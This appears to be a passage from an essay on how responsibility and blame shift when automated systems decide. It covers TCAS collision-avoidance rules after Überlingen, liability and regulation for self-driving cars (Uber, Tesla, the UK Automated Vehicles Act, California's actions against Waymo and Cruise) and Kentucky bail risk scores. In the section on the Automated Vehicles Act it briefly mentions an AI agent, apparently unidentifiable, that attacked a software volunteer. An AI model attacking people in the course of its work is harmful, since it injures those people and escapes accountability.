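Pilots had conflicting guidance on what to do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned in one document that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but in another left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Europe's joint aviation authorities told pilots who received contradictory orders to follow TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual described visual lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important protection, and TCAS as an additional instrument. TCAS's manufacturer called the system a backup to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow its advisories even against a controller's clearance.

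Officials could not agree on what the rules had been, even after the collision. In DW's *Air Traffic Review Exposes Fatal Flaws* (2002), a EUROCONTROL manager pointed to ICAO training guidance from 1997 that favoured TCAS. A Russian transport official replied that no binding document gave priority to either TCAS or the controller, so the decision belonged to the commander. Fischer, a German adviser on air navigation, argued in a letter to *Flight International* that ICAO's rules favoured the controller. The Russian official seems closest to the truth, judging by the texts the BFU collected. Most of them favoured TCAS, but none settled the question for every crew.

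The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Russian programme included 40 hours of theory, but its practical part took place in an aircraft on the ground.

### Giving the machine precedence

Japanese investigators had already identified the problem in their inquiry into flight 907, which led them to ask for international rules giving TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions (Fullbrook, 2002). Their report appeared eleven days after Überlingen. The BFU made a similar recommendation, and in November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They can still refuse if following it would clearly endanger the aircraft.

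Ladkin thought it premature to make obedience to TCAS mandatory. Researchers had proved the system's logic correct for two aircraft but not for every arrangement of three. Nielsen's mistaken reference to traffic at two o'clock may also have convinced the Tupolev's commander that there was a third aircraft, visible to the controller but not to TCAS. If so, descending was reasonable, because the Tupolev might have hit the third aircraft if it had climbed.

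The argument about the third aircraft can explain why the crew continued to descend, but not why they started, because Nielsen mentioned the traffic about seven seconds after the descent began. The gap in the proof may matter little in practice. A EUROCONTROL study of radar data from more than nine million flight hours found 1,084 encounters that triggered an advisory, and none involved more than two aircraft.

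Ladkin's other complaint concerned the core of TCAS's design. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse an advisory, changing "descend" to "climb, climb now", if the first order was not working. The two jets stayed at almost the same height while they closed at 700 knots, but the conditions programmed for a reversal were never met. The older version on the Japanese aircraft could not reverse an advisory in that situation.

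Engineers had proposed a change to the reversal logic before the collision. According to MiGFlug, EUROCONTROL later concluded that the change would have made the Boeing climb and prevented the accident. The revised software, version 7.1, is now required in Europe and elsewhere. The system now depends less on every crew obeying, because one crew's advisory can change when the other crew go the wrong way.

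### How often pilots obey

Pilots often do not follow advisories as precisely as the rule requires. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The larger radar study, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, and serviceability, examined 1,176 advisories in busy European airspace. They measured compliance in two ways:

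| | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft had reached the required vertical speed | 38% | 55% |
| Same, with allowance for reaction time and realistic acceleration | 55% | 54% |

Pilots did worse on the most important orders, those to climb or descend. By either measure, at most about a third followed them correctly. Most of the other advisories were orders to level off, typically issued because the aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude too fast.

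A large part of the shortfall in these figures comes from sluggish responses rather than disobedience. With the allowance for reaction time, another 31% of crews were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, though too weakly, and only 1% had changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. The stricter measure counted 34% as moving the wrong way, partly because an aircraft that is still climbing when it receives an order to level off has had little time to stop. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that this measure overcounts such cases.

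Still, 23% or 24% of crews had made no detectable response eight seconds after a climb or descend order. The study did not investigate why. Lack of practice may be part of the reason, since the data imply about one advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, or one a decade for a pilot who flies 700 hours a year.

TCAS seems to help a great deal even when pilots follow its orders imperfectly. Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed* gives an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more when pilots comply better. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews fly the manoeuvre correctly. If the autopilot is engaged, it can fly the manoeuvre itself.

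### Who answered for the deaths

The fullest explanation of the Überlingen collision came from the BFU, which had no power to punish anyone. German law makes preventing future accidents the sole purpose of its investigations and excludes assigning blame or liability. The bureau could therefore publish the cockpit conversations and the control room's failings without deciding who was liable. It named Nielsen's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes, and contradictory rules and Skyguide's tolerance of single-controller night shifts as the underlying ones. Few of the families in the American mining cases received a comparably full explanation.

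Vitaly Kaloyev, an architect from Russia whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, went to Nielsen's home near Zurich in February 2004 and killed him. The report came out that May. A Swiss court convicted Kaloyev in 2005, and he left prison in November 2007. Nielsen had made serious mistakes, but he was working with disabled equipment and under a staffing arrangement that his managers allowed, so he was at least partly what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

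Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with manslaughter. In September 2007 a court convicted four of them, all managers, and acquitted the other four. Three of the managers received suspended sentences and the fourth received a fine.

In Japan, the courts punished the controllers. Mainichi Shimbun's *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss* (2003) reported that police wanted charges against the trainee controller, the supervising controller and the 747's captain, accusing the captain of failing to follow TCAS. Prosecutors charged only the controllers. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, but an appeal court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2010.

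Who had to pay compensation for the Überlingen collision depended partly on whether Germany had validly handed over control of its airspace. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports that a court in Konstanz ruled that Germany must compensate Bashkirian Airlines for Skyguide's failures. According to the court, as quoted in Business Recorder, the "sovereign task of securing air space" had never effectively passed to Switzerland. Germany was therefore liable even though it had let a foreign company direct its air traffic for years.

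Bashkirian had asked for €2.6 million, while DHL and 19 insurers sued Germany for €36 million. Skyguide's insurer tried to recover money from Bashkirian, arguing that the airline's pilot was partly at fault, but Expatica (2008) reported that the Konstanz court rejected this claim too. Bashkirian and Germany settled in late 2013, according to Travel Radar, before the courts had made a final ruling on the legal issues.

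Families also sued the makers of the equipment, Honeywell and ACSS. Spanish courts ordered the companies to pay compensation even though the equipment had "worked as intended", and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in 2015.

The rule that TCAS advisories take precedence over a controller's instructions changed what pilots can be blamed for. Under American guidance from 2001, a crew that did not respond to an advisory was already effectively taking responsibility for the safety of the flight. Pilots can now cite the rule in their defence if they follow an advisory, and must justify themselves if they don't. The rule therefore shifts some of the risk of blame away from pilots, but only if they give up the decision.

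### Why aviation could accept the rule

With about 35 seconds left, a person has no time to review the machine's order. Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second. Pilots can't rely on looking out of the window either, since the Japanese investigators found that at high speed and altitude it is practically impossible to judge another aircraft's motion correctly until that aircraft is very close. Matthias observes that a machine may have better information than its supervisor, which here is a reason to obey it.

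The transfer of authority is also small. TCAS decides only whether an aircraft should climb or descend and how fast, and its authority ends when the conflict ends. A needless advisory usually causes only a brief change of altitude. Pilots and controllers would have had far more to lose if TCAS had also chosen routes or decided which flights could land.

A shared standard matters more here than in most decisions, because a pilot who overrules TCAS can make it dangerous for another crew to obey it. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program does not make the program dangerous for other doctors to follow. Even a pilot with excellent judgement therefore has a reason to obey TCAS, as long as the other crew are likely to obey it too.

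Regulators also had nearly ten years of experience with TCAS when ICAO gave it precedence, because the United States had required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. Its record was imperfect, and the flaw in its reversal logic had not been fixed. Regulators acted anyway because two encounters had shown that leaving the choice to each crew was worse.

Finally, although pilots gave up authority, they kept the right to refuse an order that would clearly endanger the aircraft. Controllers can no longer overrule the system, but under ICAO's procedures they also stop being responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its clearance to follow an advisory. They become responsible again when the crew report that they are returning to the clearance.

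## Self-driving cars: from the driver to the company

TCAS takes one kind of decision away from pilots for about half a minute, whereas a self-driving car makes every driving decision on a journey, among people who have no training in dealing with it and never agreed to share the road with it. Traffic law has traditionally put most of the responsibility for those decisions on the driver, who can be sued or prosecuted and can lose their licence. A company can easily take over the lawsuits, but the threat of losing a driving licence doesn't apply to it.

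### Two crashes with a person at the wheel

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme.

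The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded her previous movements each time it reclassified her, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software registered an imminent collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it held back the brakes for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

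The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. A county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the death.

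So the company paid and the employee was punished. Vasquez only partly fits the common description of her as a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system she barely controls. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. But Uber had chosen to have one person sit alone for hours watching a machine that rarely needed help, and had disabled the automatic braking system that might have compensated for a lapse, and no court ever ruled on those decisions.

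A civil jury in Florida held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes how George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked SUV. He had engaged Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to supervise, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

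McGee settled with the plaintiffs, which left Tesla as the only defendant in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, but Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her reasoning that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. It also reports her remark that owners might find it hard to learn the system's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

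In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette Law School, 2025). That is in line with experiments in which people blame the human more than the car when both make mistakes. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed a third of that, split into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to CBT News. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

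Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's reputation for safety misled McGee and that the car was defective. In November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

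The argument on appeal is largely about punitive damages. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The first objection is weak because a company can behave very badly and still contribute less to a crash than a driver who isn't looking. The second depends on how Tesla described Autopilot and what it knew about how people used it, and the jury spent weeks hearing about both.

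It probably also mattered who the victims were. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) says that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were at the roadside and had never chosen to use Autopilot. Tesla could say that McGee had ignored its warnings, but it had not warned Benavides or Angulo.

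### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain is trying to settle these questions before self-driving cars arrive. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts with a "self-driving test", which a car passes if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally, at least in specified places and conditions. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings ready to intervene immediately. Uber's test car and McGee's Tesla would both fail because each needed a person to watch the road, so the Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee.

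The government can authorise a car that passes the test, and must then name an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity has general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to pass the test, and it must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. A public register records who it is, so a British crash victim will be able to look up the company behind the car, whereas nobody could find the person behind the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software volunteer.

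The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to take control but aren't exercising it. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user can still be prosecuted. Users also commit an offence if they switch the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

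Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The car has asked the user to take over, and the time it allowed has run out.
- The user has left the car parked or stopped somewhere illegal and walked away.
- The car has entered a road without paying a toll or charge.
- The feature is running somewhere it has no authorisation to run, because the user tampered with the equipment or knew that someone else had.

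The request to take over, or "transition demand", is probably the most important of these, because it is hardest to say who is driving during a handover. Every user must be able to notice the demand, including people with disabilities who are legally allowed to drive. The car must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and drive safely and legally in the meantime. It must also be able to cope if the user never responds.

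Some vehicles have no user-in-charge because they carry only passengers or nobody. A licensed operator must then detect and respond to problems during the journey. It is a crime to put a vehicle on the road without either a person in control or both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the vehicle's user, without proof of fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This resembles the workers' compensation laws, except that victims keep the right to sue and can claim ordinary damages for pain as well as lost earnings. The insurer can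 reduce the payment if the victim was careless too.

### One crash under the British rules

Suppose a woman is reading a novel on the motorway while an authorised feature drives her car. The car detects a lane closure ahead and gives her ten seconds to take over (the Act does not specify how long she must get). Around this time, the car hits a motorcyclist. Whether she can be prosecuted for the driving depends on the order of events.

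| What happened | Her position in criminal law |
|---|---|
| The car hits the motorcyclist before asking her to take over. | She is immune. |
| The car hits him six seconds after asking. | She is still immune, because the ten seconds have not run out. |
| She takes the wheel after eight seconds and hits him a second later. | If the collision results from something the car did before the handover, she is immune unless her own driving then fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. |
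| She goes on reading, and the car hits him after the ten seconds have run out. | The law treats her like a driver who sat at the wheel and did nothing. She is immune only if the crash happened because the car failed to cope safely with her silence. |

The motorcyclist's claim is simpler. In the first two cases, the insurer pays him under the 2018 Act. The same is probably true in the fourth, since nobody had taken control from the car. In the third, he may have to show that the woman drove carelessly, but her insurer would normally still pay.

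The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorised self-driving entity's authorisation after a single traffic infraction by the car. Under the Act, it can also demand documents and interviews, and issue compliance notices and fines. Statutory inspectors can examine crashes and report their findings, much as air accident investigators do.

Managers risk prison mainly for dishonesty. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it has to provide. If the regulations require it, the company must name an individual responsible for that information, and this person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. Any senior manager who consented to the offence is guilty too. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed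 or seriously injured someone. But the Act creates no offence for a company whose software drives badly if its application was honest. Prosecutors could try the general law on corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross failure in how the organisation managed its activities.

The UK Parliament requires the woman to prove that she was a user-in-charge and that no takeover period had expired. In practice, this would be difficult because nearly all of the evidence is in the car's records, which the company holds. If she says that the car failed to handle her silence, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. The government can require companies to collect and share data, but the immunity will be worth much less if companies don't have to share that data with users under investigation.

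### What is in force in Britain

These protections do not cover anyone yet. The payment rules in the 2018 Act came into force in 2021 but applied only to vehicles on a government list, which was still empty when Parliament decided in 2024 to replace it with the new authorisations. The government cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. It has been aiming to pilot taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

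Consultation on authorisation, handovers, operator licensing and other details has continued into 2026. The safety standard is likely to be the most contested part. The Act requires the principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer British roads overall. A careful and competent driver is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting.

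It is not clear how regulators would measure a self-driving car's safety. They could judge its conduct, such as whether it does what a careful driver would do when a child runs out from behind a bus, or its outcomes, such as how often it injures people per million miles. A car could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might almost never injure anyone and still drive into a road closure that no careful driver would enter.

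### Tickets for a car with no driver

Unlike Britain, California had to write its rules when driverless cars were already on the road. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. It belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs the largest American robotaxi service. There was no driver to ticket, so the police could only tell Waymo about the mistake. The Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* explains that officers could issue citations for moving violations only to a licensed person, because the citation counted against that person's licence.

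Legislators had already passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but it needed regulations to take effect. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data, review the incident and tell the company to fix the problem.

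Neither the regulation nor the statute behind it sets a fine for these notices, although newspapers called them tickets. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, also says that a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and it lets the company dispute what happened. A notice is a formal report to the DMV, which controls the company's permit. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of these vehicles, suggests in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that this may be more useful than a fine. He argues that a few hundred dollars mean little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

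State Senator Dave Cortese was less hopeful, telling CBS News that the rules might not change much in the short term (*Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). He has proposed a bill that would limit how many cars one remote operator can monitor. On this view, the person nearest to the decision still matters, even if they work in an office many miles from the car.

San Francisco's parking tickets support Koopman's point about fines. A city can fine a parked car's owner whether or not the car has a driver. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. It received almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. The fleet was growing, so each car may have parked illegally no more often than before,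 but there is no sign that the fines made Waymo stop.

### The order that took Waymo off the freeways

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used a much stronger power and barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

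The DMV was worried because the problem kept returning, though nobody had been hurt and none of the cars on Route 101 had hit anything. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct how the software handled construction zones and closed ramps, and it later resumed the rides. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made those corrections.

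The regulations let the DMV impose such a restriction at once. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the deficiencies. Waymo continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

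On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where an officer directs traffic. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo has the most substantial safety record of any robotaxi company, and it looks very good. Waymo currently reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone, over the miles its cars have driven without a safety driver (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, it reported 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025).

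The company, which has an interest in the result, made these comparisons itself. It took the human crash rates from records for the areas where it operates. But American companies must also report crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check at least part of the calculation. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed the federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars.

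Raw crash counts are much less useful. *California to Waymo* (2026), an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, notes that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. That share mostly reflects how many of the state's autonomous cars are Waymos. The counts also don't adjust for mileage, and they include crashes that other drivers caused.

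It is hard to compare self-driving cars with human drivers on deaths, because deaths are rare even with human drivers, at a little over one per 100 million miles in the United States. If a fleet drives *N* miles without a death, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit of its true death rate at about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. The fleet would therefore need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as ordinary drivers. Injuries are common enough to compare sooner, so Waymo's injury figures are more informative than any claim about deaths. Those figures may be a poor guide to safety on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers only in 2025.

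The comparison is also with human drivers in general, while Britain's standard is a careful and competent driver. If careful drivers cause injuries at half the average rate, a car with 82% fewer injury crashes than average would still have 64% fewer than a careful driver (18% of the average rate against 50%). Waymo would probably pass such an outcome test by a comfortable margin, unless careful drivers are several times safer than average.

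But these statistics don't count driving into a construction zone without hitting anyone, or stopping in front of a fire engine. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that the data show autonomous vehicles to be safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often cannot understand context. The DMV's finding is compatible with Waymo's injury record, which doesn't show that road workers on Route 101 were safe.

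### Can a permit replace a driver's licence?

Regulators use points on a driving licence to warn bad drivers and eventually take them off the road. They can use a permit to do the same with a company, and in some ways this works better. Every Waymo runs essentially the same software, so one restriction changes the whole fleet's behaviour overnight, while banning one reckless person leaves the others driving. The DMV can also fit the restriction to the fault, as it did when it prohibited driving on freeways but still allowed it on city streets. Koopman told *The New York Times* that the order was firmer than regulators' earlier actions. He expected it to hurt the company, because airport trips are valuable and much slower without freeways.

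The same uniformity means a fault appears everywhere at once, and software updates don't always fix it. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them from passing school buses while the buses' red lights are flashing. Federal investigators are now examining whether the update failed, because most of the violations they are reviewing happened after it.

It is also hard to decide how many violations should lead to a company losing its permit. California can suspend a driver who collects four points in a year, and an ordinary moving violation is worth one. By the time of a California State Assembly paper, Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, which would take a person who drives 12,000 miles a year about 5,100 years. If the fleet were allowed as many points per mile as that person, it could collect more than 20,000. If the limit were four points for the whole company, it might lose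 its permit within days. Neither limit makes sense, so regulators have to judge how serious a pattern of violations is, and a company with many customers and good lawyers will contest that judgement more effectively than an individual motorist.

Suspending a company's permit, the strongest penalty, does work as a threat. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Officials said Cruise had not shown them footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The fine was small for a company that had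 spent billions, but losing the permits left it without a business in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A permit doesn't hold any particular person responsible for the driving. A motorist who gets points on their licence pays more for insurance and may lose their job, but when the DMV restricts a fleet, the engineers who wrote the construction-zone software may face no similar consequences. That may be acceptable, since the aim is to fix the software and engineers who fear punishment are more likely to hide faults. It is harder to accept when managers knew about a danger and said nothing. California requires whoever completes a company's safety documents to sign them under penalty of perjury. Britain's offences go further, because they also cover information that a company should have provided but didn't.

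### The risk that stays with pedestrians

A common objection to all of these arrangements is that they protect the people who use self-driving cars and the companies that sell them, but leave the remaining danger to everyone else on the street. Users get legal immunity and free time, and companies get a market. Pedestrians get none of these benefits and can opt out of the risk only by staying at home.

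The objection that pedestrians never agreed to share the street with robotaxis is partly an objection to cars in general, since they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, pedestrians gain more than almost anyone from the switch to robotaxis, and banning robotaxis to protect them might well lead to more injuries.

The objection is stronger when it concerns particular groups, because average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Road workers have learned to expect human drivers to slow down for cones and flashing lights, so they have good reason to worry about a car that sometimes drives through the cones. The British Act aims for safer roads overall, but its provision on safety principles doesn't require that every group of road users be at least as safe as before. The Act also requires the government to consult organisations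 that represent road users, which gives pedestrians some influence over the standard but no veto.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car had braked hard and hit the child at a much lower speed than it otherwise would have, and that this demonstrated the safety benefit. Two federal agencies opened investigations, so the company will at least have to explain the collision to investigators who can check its account.

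Claiming compensation is harder in California than it will be in Britain. An injured pedestrian in California generally has to prove that the company was negligent or that the car was defective, which can mean hiring experts to examine software that the company knows far better than they do. California gives the pedestrian some help by requiring companies to show, before they receive a permit, that they can pay up to $5 million in damages. Their cars must also record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before any collision and keep the data for three years. Once the British rules take effect, a pedestrian there will only have to show that the car caused the accident while it was driving itself, and any argument about the software will be between the insurer and the manufacturer.

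## Bail decisions in Kentucky: a recommendation that shields the judge

Unlike TCAS and self-driving software, which take decisions away from people, the algorithms used in American bail decisions only advise the judge. Advice can still shift some of the responsibility, because a judge who follows it may be able to share the blame if the decision turns out badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to measure how much such advice alters judges' decisions.

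### Bail and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge may require money bail, a sum the defendant must post before leaving jail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court.

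In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) gives the example of Keith White. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested White in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

Newspapers can report it when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who fears criticism therefore has a reason to set money bail too often.

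Risk scores are supposed to improve the predictions behind bail decisions. Kentucky has used some form of them since 1976. The version it introduced in March 2011 was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a past felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

A defendant with a pending case, an old misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug use and no verified local address gets 13 points, or moderate risk. If the defendant also has no verified means of support, the total is 14, or high risk. A pretrial officer, who is a court employee, could tell the judge the risk level over the phone, but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

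### Two theories about a recommendation

On 8 June 2011, a law took effect that recommended against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores and made no recommendation for those with high scores. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and saying "flight risk" to the pretrial officer was enough.

About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had waived money bail in less than a third of cases before the law. To match existing practice, legislators would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The checklist ranked defendants by risk but could not determine how many should be released without money bail, so legislators decided that by choosing the cutoff.

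Judges could already learn the risk level, so Albright could use the new law to test two theories of why a recommendation might matter. One is that judges learn something about the defendant from it. If so, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could learn from "we recommend no money bail" only that the score was low or moderate.

The other theory is that the recommendation lowers the cost to the judge of a visible mistake. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

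*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest if released without money bail, *B* is the blame the judge would then suffer, *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose *B* is 10, *D* is 4 and *q* is one half. The judge sets money bail whenever *p* is above 20%. If a recommendation to be lenient cuts *B* to 6, the threshold rises to about 33%. A defendant with a 25% chance of misconduct would have faced money bail before the law and would avoid it afterwards. This theory predicts more leniency for low and moderate scores and no change for high ones.

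The effect, which Albright describes as reduced "liability", is a lower risk of blame, in the form of bad publicity or a lost election. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

### What happened after June 2011

Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

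A difference-in-differences analysis compares how two groups changed. Among defendants with low or moderate scores, the share who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points more than it did in the high-score group, an increase of about half from a base of 31%. Some increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Defendants with high scores did not benefit, as they should have if judges had simply become more lenient in the summer of 2011. The two groups had been moving in parallel before the law, although the data cover less than twelve weeks of that period.

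The other method, difference-in-discontinuities, compares only defendants close to the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is nearly the same risk as someone who scores 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Some of this gap had other causes, because judges were also told that the first group was "moderate" risk and the second "high", and people who scored 14 more often had a felony conviction. Both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation.

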